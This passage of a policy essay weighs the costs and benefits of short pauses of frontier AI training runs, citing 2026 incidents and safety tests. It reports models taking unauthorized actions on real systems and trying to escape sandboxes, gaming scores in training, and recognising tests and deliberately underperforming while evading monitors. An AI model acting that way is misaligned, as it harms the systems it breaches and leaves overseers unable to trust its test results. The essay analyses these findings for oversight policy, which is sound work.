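This is about a sixth of the 1.5% threshold for a pause with a review. Repairs have a lower threshold because they don't lead the authority to condemn any safe runs. But if engineers could do the same work while training continued, the pause would only prevent harm during those two weeks. If a dangerous run has a 5% chance of doing its harm in that time, the threshold rises to 5%, as it does for a review that catches 80% of dangerous runs. The calculation leaves out the running costs of the safeguards, which would raise both figures.

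An authority that ordered a two-week pause on 7 August would have had to decide by 21 August, eleven days before OpenAI announced its finding, whereas the 45 days in the FRONTIER Act would have been enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. Her approach suits repairs, because someone can check whether they are finished, but it is riskier for an investigation, which may never reach a clear answer.

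Outside reviewers can work quickly once they have access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. But they published on 26 August, about six weeks after the last events they examined, so a two-week review would need reviewers who could start almost immediately.

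### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause on 31 August 2026 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. After its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run by outside organizations, the company suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of practice tasks, with the tools the model can use and the rules for scoring it. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

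*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the announcement, describes the pause as similar to OpenAI's but apparently smaller. The two pauses also had similar purposes. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic said it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run.

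Anthropic also suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly suspended its own cyber tests. This was a sensible precaution, because the incidents had happened during such tests, as had OpenAI's. But stopping the tests that measure the danger reduces what reviewers can find out, and they may have to spend part of a short pause making their tests safe before they can run any.

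In the meantime, the company searched the records of its recent internal tests. It found no case in which a model had broken out of a sandbox to reach outside resources, although models had exploited configuration errors. The records already existed, so this search didn't depend on stopping the training. When most training resumed, Anthropic still hadn't answered the harder questions of how far the models realized they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs.

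An earlier episode is better evidence that stopping can improve a review. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its reviewers could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, which let the reviewers catch up. It also rebuilt the review process and asked the teams responsible to test and repair their work. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or scoring rules that a model could cheat.

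The freeze applied to changes in the environments, though, so an authority might get the same benefit without stopping a training run. Some faults also remained after the freeze. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty environments as false positives, and it suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the summer's incidents.

Some useful experiments require more training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than several of the company's public models. The experiment supported Anthropic's suspicion that cheating during training can lead a model to attempt harm elsewhere. An order banning all training during a review would rule out such experiments and the smaller runs that OpenAI used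 to test its safeguards.

Almost all the evidence about what these pauses achieved comes from the companies that ordered them. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. A rule that listed in advance the questions each review had to answer would also make it easier to judge whether the time was well spent.

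### What waiting can teach

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster is equally likely to happen at any time, so each year without one makes it slightly more likely that the technology is safe. Some industries that have adopted the technology won't be able to abandon it after a disaster, so it is better to adopt gradually.

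In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the industries using the technology can't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

This kind of learning is much too slow to justify a two-week pause. In the worked example, two quiet weeks would lower the probability of disaster from 20% to 19.97%, while a review that found no danger would be as reassuring as about thirty quiet years. The model therefore offers little support for a short pause unless reviewers actively look for the danger.

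Gans disputes the assumption, which he calls "lab learning", that people can learn without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognize many possible misuses without widespread adoption.

Laboratory tests are useful for things that behave much the same outside the laboratory, as most drugs and building materials do, but less useful when the harm depends on how people respond. Gans gives the example of AI in education, which may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess but may also give them new, personalized ways to learn. A short trial would probably catch only the direct effects.

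In Gans's model, the chance to learn from laboratory research is a reason to delay only if adoption is irreversible and the planner expects the technology to do more good than harm. If adoption is reversible, the planner can use the technology now and drop it if the laboratory finds a problem.

Developers can partly reverse training by returning to a saved version of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model was learning to game its scores, so it corrected the training environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. It lost only three days of training, and reviewers had learned something by letting the run continue. But restoring a checkpoint can't undo a break-in at another company or recover a stolen copy of a model, so a pause is easier to justify when the warning is about harm like this.

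Gans also shows how accurate a laboratory has to be before its results can change a decision. In the earlier example with his payoffs, when nothing more could be learned, adoption was worthwhile only if the probability of damage was 25% or less. If the probability starts at 50%, a clean laboratory result justifies adoption only if the laboratory would have caught at least two thirds of real harms.

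Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, concludes that the reason to pause is to learn about the harms during the pause. Acemoglu and Lensman would probably accept much of this. They acknowledge in their conclusion that early adoption may help people learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few industries. They and Gans disagree mostly about where particular harms become visible.

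### Which dangers a stopped run can reveal

Reviewers can study some dangers of a training run well while it is stopped and others hardly at all.

| Possible danger | What reviewers can learn with the run stopped |
|---|---|
| An ability the model already has | A lot, by testing the latest checkpoint |
| Weak containment or faulty training tasks | A lot, by inspecting and attacking the environments |
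| A tendency to act outside its instructions | Something, but the model may behave differently in tests |
| An ability that would appear later in training | Little, unless they train an isolated copy further |
| Harm from the way people use a released model | Very little |

Dangers in the last row can't justify pausing a training run for review. Reviewers would learn almost nothing about lost jobs or misinformation during a two-week pause, so an authority worried about those should regulate the model's release instead.

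Abilities that appear later in training are the hardest case, because they are often the reason for wanting to stop. Tests could show what Astra was able to do, but the large run OpenAI had on hold was for Astra's successors. OpenAI's smaller runs were a reasonable compromise, although a small run may not predict everything about a large one.

Reviewers have more to study now than they had a few years ago. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, so Amodei compares studying them for the risks of agents to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

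The experiments at Anthropic support him, since researchers could hardly have studied how an agent breaks out of a sandbox before models were able to try. But his argument supports slowing down more than it supports short pauses. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment, and he says that pacing does not mean halting training. Researchers can also study existing models while the next one trains. A pause helps them if the study and the training need the same people or computers, or if the next model would otherwise arrive before they had finished.

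Another of Amodei's proposals might help short reviews more. He wants outside evaluators to have permanent, employee-like access to each frontier company, and has committed Anthropic to this. Evaluators who already knew the training systems could start work on the day of an alarm.

### Why tests can remain inconclusive

It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. For example, a successful attack on a hardened browser is strong evidence that a model is capable of such attacks, but a failed attempt is ambiguous. OpenAI reached a firm conclusion that Astra was capable of them in under four weeks, but ruling the ability out could easily have taken longer.

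Tests of a model's behavior have a similar weakness. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable in every setting.

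Part of the problem is that tests can miss rare failures. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of passing all of 300 independent tests. Running more tests helps, but only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored instead of only working on the task. The more serious case is "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI measures only the metagaming that a model writes down in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, so it would miss a model that recognized a test without writing this down.

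The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Reviewers therefore can't rely on the monitors to catch a model that hides its abilities. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it hides its abilities of its own accord. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, concludes that Astra's awareness of tests and skill at evading monitors make it hard to be confident about its good alignment results.

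Inconclusive reviews change both s (dangerous runs caught) and f (safe runs condemned), and the effect depends on how the authority responds to them. Suppose 30% of reviews are inconclusive, for safe and dangerous runs alike, and the rest are as accurate as before.

| What happens after an inconclusive review | s | f | Pausing beats continuing above | Halting beats pausing above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
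| No reviews are inconclusive | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.5% | 30% |
| Training resumes | 0.56 | 0.07 | 1.6% | 17% |
| Training stays halted | 0.86 | 0.37 | 4.3% | 30% |

Resuming training after an inconclusive review lets more dangerous runs through, while keeping it halted permanently stops more than a third of safe runs and means the authority needs almost three times as much evidence to order a pause. At the worked example's 8.3% probability of danger, resuming is slightly better, with an expected loss of 45 units against 48 for keeping it halted. Both losses are much higher than the 28 units expected when every review gives an answer, but lower than the 83 expected if the run continues without a review.

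The definition of "danger" also affects f. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had a critical ability and then released it with safeguards it considered sufficient. An authority that ordered a lasting halt whenever it confirmed such an ability would stop many models that their developers could contain. If it also examined the safeguards, it would make fewer of these mistakes, but its reviewers would have more to do in the same two weeks.

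A model that behaves well only in tests is a worse problem than an inconclusive result, because the review appears to have succeeded. Suppose half the dangerous models that reviewers would normally catch recognize the tests and pass them. The true value of s is then 0.4, but the authority still believes it is 0.8. If a run with a 20% probability of danger gets a clean result, the authority calculates that the probability has fallen to 5% and lets training resume. The correct figure is 14%, well above the 9.1% needed for a lasting halt.

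Reviewers can partly guard against this by trying their tests on a model they know is dangerous, as Kaur describes. They could use Anthropic's deliberately flawed model, since the simulations did expose its behavior. But Anthropic trained that model on tasks that rewarded cheating and did not train it to recognize tests and behave well in them. Catching it is therefore weak evidence about how often the same tests would catch a model that had learned to do both.

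## What a short pause costs

The worked example sets the loss from a pause, c, at 2 units, a fiftieth of the loss from halting a safe run for good. Premise 2, that a short pause does little harm if the alarm is false, depends on c being roughly that small, which is so far only an assumption. A pause leaves chips and staff idle, gives rivals time to catch up and delays whatever good the model would do. Restarting the run also takes some effort, and rushing to make up for lost time may create new risks. Some of these losses come all at once instead of growing a little each day.

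### Chips, staff and restarting

Idle computing is the easiest part to estimate. The company xAI opened its Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In its technical report on V3 that year, DeepSeek valued an hour on a similar chip at $2, which was roughly the rental price. Leaving 100,000 such chips idle for two weeks would therefore cost

100,000 × $2 × 24 × 14 = $67 million.

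This assumes that every chip stops, that the company can't use the chips for other work or rent them out, and that $2 is still a fair price. Clusters have grown since 2024 and use newer, more expensive chips, so pausing a frontier run today could easily cost several times as much. As a rough check, Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000, which would put the cluster's purchase price at $3.1 billion. Two weeks is about 1% of a four-year working life, which comes to $30 million before electricity, buildings and the owner's profit.

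Assuming that every chip stops probably overstates the cost of a pause, because a company could use the chips to serve customers, run the review or refine models it has already trained. When Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company would use the computing power for later phases of training. That would make the delay cheaper, but some training would continue.

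The values of c and H affect the evidence threshold only through their ratio. A finished frontier model is usually worth far more than the chip time used to train it. If halting a safe run for good loses $5 billion, one unit is $50 million, and the chips left idle by a two-week pause come to 1.3 units. If a lasting halt wasted only computing, the price of chips would cancel out of the ratio, and c would be 16 units instead of 2, because two weeks is 16% of a 90-day run.

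Staff would add less to the cost. Five hundred researchers who each cost $1 million a year would add $19 million, or 0.4 units, if they did nothing for two weeks, and most of them would have other work to do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work before its delay and was moving more than 100 others. As part of his case for pausing, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which a company moves people to alignment and product work rather than firing them.

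Restarting itself costs close to nothing. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days while it trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024. The chips still did useful work more than 90% of the time, so the average interruption lost less than 17 minutes. On the 100,000-chip cluster, 17 minutes is worth about $57,000.

The other fixed costs are larger. They include assembling the reviewers, explaining the stop to customers and investors, and checking the run before it resumes. This takes about as much work for a two-day pause as for a two-month one, and if an authority ordered many very short pauses, the work would have to be repeated for each. Companies may also find it harder to stop when an outsider sets the terms. Irving points out that a company pausing voluntarily can define the pause around its own teams and projects, which disrupts less of its other work.

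### Ground lost to rivals

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

This loss rises sharply once a pause outlasts the developer's lead. A developer with a three-month lead may hardly notice a two-week pause, while one with a ten-day lead loses first place. In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic held back an early version of Claude for fear of starting an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei's estimate that the world probably gained a few months, and reports his view that the decision had a clear business cost.

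An authority usually won't know how large a developer's lead is. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to 90 days, and the nearest rival keeps training. The developer then has a 16% chance of losing first place during a two-week pause and a 47% chance during a six-week pause. The loss would happen on a single day, but because the authority doesn't know which day, the chance that it has happened rises steadily from the start of the pause. So an authority can't assume that a pause is harmless to the developer's position just because it is short.

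Customers may also leave suddenly once a competitor's model is good enough to justify switching. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers.

wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends heavily on investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" from which the field would struggle to recover. This may be true of a long general moratorium, but it poorly describes what followed the pauses of summer 2026. Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

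### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the models' weights from theft and improve their alignment. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

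No alarm prompted this pause, so it was not provisional, and it probably cost less than a provisional pause of the same length would. Anthropic chose the date and stopped before the run began, so it could plan other uses for the chips. An order to stop mid-run would leave it less time to plan.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, besides this delay, Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and that some launches slipped as a result. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Amodei called these delays to release and internal use "costly" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

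Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the open that morning and closed up 15.9%. A single day's price is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had traded for less than two weeks, and rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend. But a rise of that size would be surprising if investors had expected the delay to do serious commercial damage.

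### Why six weeks may delay progress by only two or three days

Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. On this estimate, Anthropic would make up about 94% of the lost time.

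Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days can both be right, because a delay can hurt a company's position in the market without slowing the technology much. Six weeks is a long time to be late with a product when competitors are a few months behind. But researchers keep improving their methods while a run waits, so the run is better when it starts.

Waiting periods slow progress more. Amodei proposes that after training a significantly more capable model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Companies can still train models and do research with older ones during the wait, but it applies again to every new model, so the effects add up.

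| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, and he stresses that the uncertainty is wide. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's separate run of the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They explain that the effect is modest because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

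A simpler calculation gives a higher figure for the short wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. If progress stopped completely during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add 84 days. He considers even this hopelessly inadequate, and he suspects there would be fewer than six generations.

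All these figures support premise 2 in one respect. If delaying one run by six weeks sets AI back by less than three days, a false alarm would barely delay new medicines or slow growth. But such a small delay also means that a pause does little to hold off dangerous AI in general. It protects people from the paused run while it is paused, and hardly at all from anything else the company or its rivals are doing.

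The threshold for pausing rather than investigating during training is c/(rsL). Moving the paused work to other projects doesn't lower this threshold if it reduces the harm the pause prevents by the same proportion as the cost. Weaker evidence can justify a less costly pause only if the pause still prevents most of the harm that the alarm was about.

A short pause will often help when the danger comes from one run, such as a model that has started attacking other systems during its training tasks. Stopping one run achieves much less when the danger is an ability that the whole field is approaching. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reach a similar view of an OpenAI suggestion to cap how well models predict text, which is what pretraining improves. They think that holding this ability at a fixed level for a few months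 would be good, but less useful than other ways of slowing down.

### Rivalry between states

The argument that pauses have large downsides is strongest where governments are involved. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. He also expects enormous benefits from AI, and wrote in his September essay that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In the same essay, he wrote that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived only a few years later.

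The concern about other states would also apply to a short pause if the lead were small enough. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. A two-week pause would use up 4% to 8% of a lead that size, assuming it delays the leader by the full two weeks and China doesn't slow down. By Lifland's estimates, the delay would be closer to one day.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei considers the American lead over China large enough for reasonable precautions and thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so he wants an international agreement. His argument is a serious difficulty for a long national halt, but a two-week pause is not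 intended to provide those years of slowdown.

The rivalry argument is stronger if pauses are frequent. In the worked example, eleven out of twelve alarms are false. Ten two-week pauses of the leading run in one year would use up 20 weeks, most of a six-month lead, even if each was easy to justify when ordered. An authority that considers each alarm separately will tend to miss the total delay.

A pause can also protect a lead. A rival state that stole a model's weights could catch up immediately, and Anthropic is using its delay partly to make such a theft harder. Losing six weeks is worthwhile if it prevents the loss of the whole lead, though this depends on whether the engineers needed to stop training to do the security work.

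### Whether pauses backfire

Nora Belrose, then at the AI research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a moratorium would make catastrophe more likely, for three reasons. Alignment researchers would be unable to test their ideas on more powerful models. Progress would be more abrupt once the moratorium ended, because developers would by then have better chips and methods. And some research would continue in secret or move to countries with looser rules.

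Each of these problems gets worse the longer a pause lasts, so they count for much less against a two-week pause than against the moratorium Belrose had in mind. During a short pause, researchers can keep working on the latest checkpoint. A developer wouldn't move a data center abroad to avoid a two-week delay, but one that expected many unpredictable pauses might well build its next data center elsewhere. Clear rules about when an authority can order a pause are therefore valuable because they make pauses more predictable.

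The abrupt progress after a pause affects safety as well as cost. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, warns that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", in which methods keep improving while no new model uses them, so the first training run after the pause makes a larger jump into unknown capabilities. She would therefore let training continue but make developers wait before using each new version internally.

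Two weeks of unused improvements is a small overhang, and a developer's rush to make up the time may matter more. If a company shortens its safety testing by two weeks to keep its launch date, it loses almost nothing from the pause, but the public may be worse off than without one. An authority could deal with this by requiring the usual tests in full before release, and c would then include the lost time.

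### The cost of later benefits

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks superintelligence might prevent most of the world's 170,000 deaths a day. If it would, delaying it by two weeks would result in up to 2.4 million more deaths. He also warns that a pause could expose people for longer to the dangers of existing AI, which better AI might have reduced.

The 2.4 million people who would die during a two-week delay are about 0.03% of the world's population. In Bostrom's simplest model, a person who dies just before superintelligence arrives loses about as much as each person would lose if it killed everyone. On these assumptions, a two-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.03 percentage points.

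In the worked example, with r at 5%, pausing after an alarm has a 0.33% chance (0.083 × 0.05 × 0.8) of preventing the harm. If the harm were extinction, that would be eleven times the reduction in risk that Bostrom's test requires. But most alarms concern harms much less final than extinction. If only one in twenty of the harms were extinction, the pause would reduce extinction risk by 0.017 percentage points, which would not be enough on its own to justify delaying superintelligence by two weeks.

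But pausing one run for two weeks would almost certainly delay superintelligence by less than two weeks. If the delay is proportional to Lifland's estimate for a six-week pause, it would be about a day, and the pause would have to lower the risk by only 0.002 points to be worthwhile. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger against a halt of many years than against a brief pause.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI risk, goes much further in *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026). She thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and she sees little risk that a society that stopped AI would take a very long time to restart it. If she is right about the stakes, L is so large that the authority should order a lasting halt almost regardless of c. Her second view is more useful here because it responds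 to the fear that a pause would cause an AI winter. Plenty of people would want to resume a technology with large expected profits.

### Who pays when only one country's run is flagged

A pause that binds every developer removes the relative loss, because no developer can get ahead of the others. The other losses remain, and some multiply. If one run triggers an alarm and five developers stop, five clusters may sit idle. The other four runs have shown no sign of danger, so unless they closely resemble the flagged one, their probability of danger is still about 1%. That is below the 1.5% at which even a pause with a review becomes better than continuing.

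Irving describes a way for a company that pauses alone to lose less. It stops, then resumes if the others don't follow, so it loses only the time it takes to find out. He admits that formal promises to pause if others do are harder to make than they look, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing.

This problem is hardest for an international body. Suppose it pauses an American run while a similar Chinese run continues, or the reverse. The flagged country loses ground to its rival. All of that is a loss for the flagged country, but for the world as a whole much of it is a transfer and doesn't belong in c. Amodei would strongly disagree if the country gaining ground were authoritarian.

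The two sides could therefore apply the same formula and get different answers. Let c be 2 units for the world and 20 for the flagged country, and let r be 5%. At an 8.3% probability of danger, the body should pause the run, since its threshold is 5%. The country would prefer an investigation during training to a pause at any probability below 50%, and a lasting halt to a pause at any probability above 24%, so it would never choose a pause. If some of the harm from a dangerous run would fall on other countries, it has even less reason to agree to one.

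Other members could easily compensate the flagged country for its idle chips, since $67 million is a trivial sum for governments, but compensating it for a lost lead is much harder. The rival could instead pause a comparable run for the same two weeks. This would cut the flagged country's loss from 20 units to about 2, but the world would bear two pauses, which raises c to 4 and the threshold from 5% to 10%. The alarm in the worked example would then be too weak to justify pausing, unless stopping the second run also prevents some harm.

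Uneven monitoring would make the delays from a pause even more uneven. A country that let evaluators examine its runs closely would probably set off more alarms, and so lose more time, than one that hid them. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto a pause, so neither would have to accept this imbalance for long. A workable power to pause needs similar testing on both sides, or the more open country will regret letting evaluators in.

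### How high the cost can go

The table adds up the developer's losses in units of $50 million. The expected loss from being overtaken is the chance of losing first place, 16% or 47%, times the value of first place. Nobody knows that value, so the table uses both 10 units and 50 units.

| Part of the loss | How it grows | Two weeks | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | In proportion to time | 1.3 | 4.0 |
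| Idle staff | In proportion to time | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Restarting and administration | Fixed | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Being overtaken, if first place is worth 10 | Jumps when a rival gets ahead | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Being overtaken, if first place is worth 50 | Jumps when a rival gets ahead | 7.8 | 23 |
| Total | | 3.3 or 9.5 | 9.9 or 28 |

The original figure of 2 units now looks a little low for a two-week pause, but not absurd. Most of the uncertainty comes from competition, and a better estimate of chip prices would barely reduce it. The total leaves out the public's loss from delayed benefits, which is small if the developer soon catches up.

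When the only alternatives are to continue without a review or to halt for good, a pause that costs 20 units is still the best choice if the probability of danger is between 3.7% and 24%. A pause that costs more than 63.6 units is never the best choice, but to reach that threshold, a two-week pause would have to cost almost two thirds as much as permanently abandoning a safe run.

Pausing is much harder to justify when the alternative is to investigate while training continues. With r at 5%, pausing is never the best choice once c is above 10.9 units. The lower total for two weeks, 3.3, is well below that limit and puts the threshold for pausing at 8.2%, just under the 8.3% probability of danger that follows the alarm. At the higher total, 9.5, pausing is best only if the probability is between 24% and 28%. A six-week pause can cost more and still be worthwhile, because a dangerous run would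 have about three times as long to do harm, but the limit of about 26 units is below the higher total of 28. If r for two weeks is only 1%, the limit falls to 2.4 units. Idle chips and staff account for 1.7 of those, so an authority could justify the pause only if it was confident that the developer would lose almost nothing to its rivals.

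## Whether reviewers lift a pause they imposed

A two-week pause is a small burden only if it ends after two weeks. Premise 4 is that it will, because the authority lifts the pause when the review finds no danger.

A pause can outlast its review for four reasons:

- Reviewers stay too close to the first estimate of the danger, which psychologists call anchoring.
- The people who ordered the pause are committed to that decision and read the findings in its favor.
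- Officials expect blame for a disaster that everyone sees, but not for benefits that nobody knows they lost.
- The evidence really does support keeping the run stopped.

Only the last is a good reason, and in the worked example it can't apply after a review that finds no danger. The authority should pause only runs with less than a 30% probability of danger, and such a finding lowers even 30% to 8.7%, which is below the 9.1% needed for a lasting halt. An extension is therefore justified only if the review is inconclusive or new evidence appears. The reasons are hard for outsiders to tell apart, since officials who are anchored, committed or frightened will all say that the evidence worries them. One check is to give the same file to somebody who had no part in the order and doesn't know that the run has stopped.

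### Anchoring on the first estimate

In "Judgment under Uncertainty" (*Science*, 1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the number 10, and 45% among people who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the number's effect on their estimates.

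Anchoring has replicated well. Every group of online participants in *Online panels in social science research* showed it when guessing the height of Mount Everest. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* cites a meta-analysis whose smallest effect was a correlation of 0.30, and *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* lists price estimates and legal judgments among the areas where researchers have found it. Professional training doesn't seem to remove it. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice to set a prosecutor's demand in a fictional shoplifting case. Those who rolled a total of nine gave an average sentence of about eight months, and those who rolled three gave about five.

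An expert panel reviewing a training run would probably anchor too, but on the alarm, which is real evidence, unlike a wheel spin or a dice roll. Reviewers should start from the probability the alarm implies, and their mistake would be to adjust it too little afterwards.

The weak evidence behind a provisional pause limits the harm from that mistake. In the worked example, a reviewer who never moved from 8.3% should still lift the pause, because 8.3% is too low for a lasting halt. Anchoring is harmful for runs that were paused at a probability between 9.1% and 30%. If a run started at 20%, a clean review should lower the probability to about 5%. A reviewer who moved only halfway would stop at about 13% and keep the run halted.

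Counting the alarm twice is worse. A reviewer might start at 8.3%, which already takes the alarm into account, and then raise the probability to 45% by counting the alarm again. A clean review would then lower it only to 15%, when the correct figure is 2%. Reviewers can easily make this mistake if the file opens with the alarm and nobody has written down what the 8.3% includes.

### Commitment to an earlier decision

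The classic experiment on commitment is Barry Staw's "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy" (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play a finance executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while others read that somebody else had chosen. All the students then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the divisions. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from students who had read that somebody else chose it.

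Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than in the original. Participants gave more to the division that was doing well, and who had made the first choice made no significant difference (p = 0.83). Staw's main finding, that people spend most after a bad choice of their own, did not appear either (p = 0.70).

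FORRT's online record of replications lists this failure in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, alongside a 2022 attempt with mixed results. A preregistered 2025 study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, found partial support.

The wider literature is more favorable to Staw. In *Escalation Over Time*, Jackson and colleagues (2018) cite a review of more than 160 studies that found strong evidence that people who have already spent money or time on a project tend to commit more to it. But they note that most of this research examines a single decision, whereas managers often face the same decision repeatedly. An authority that can renew a pause every few weeks also faces a repeated decision.

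The experiments apply only loosely to expert panels. Most of Białek and colleagues' participants were under 27, and none had anything at stake. But the experimenters also left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice in writing. An authority that orders a pause usually has to publish its reasons, so its position is closer to that of Staw's students. It is reasonable to worry that a panel would keep an unjustified pause in force because it had committed to it, but the evidence is far too inconsistent to estimate how often this would happen.

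Judges are a closer comparison, because a judge who rules on a preliminary injunction may later have to decide the same dispute in full. Lynch (2014), in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions*, argues that ruling on the injunction locks judges in to their first view of the case. He applies general findings from economics and psychology to judges, without an experiment of his own.

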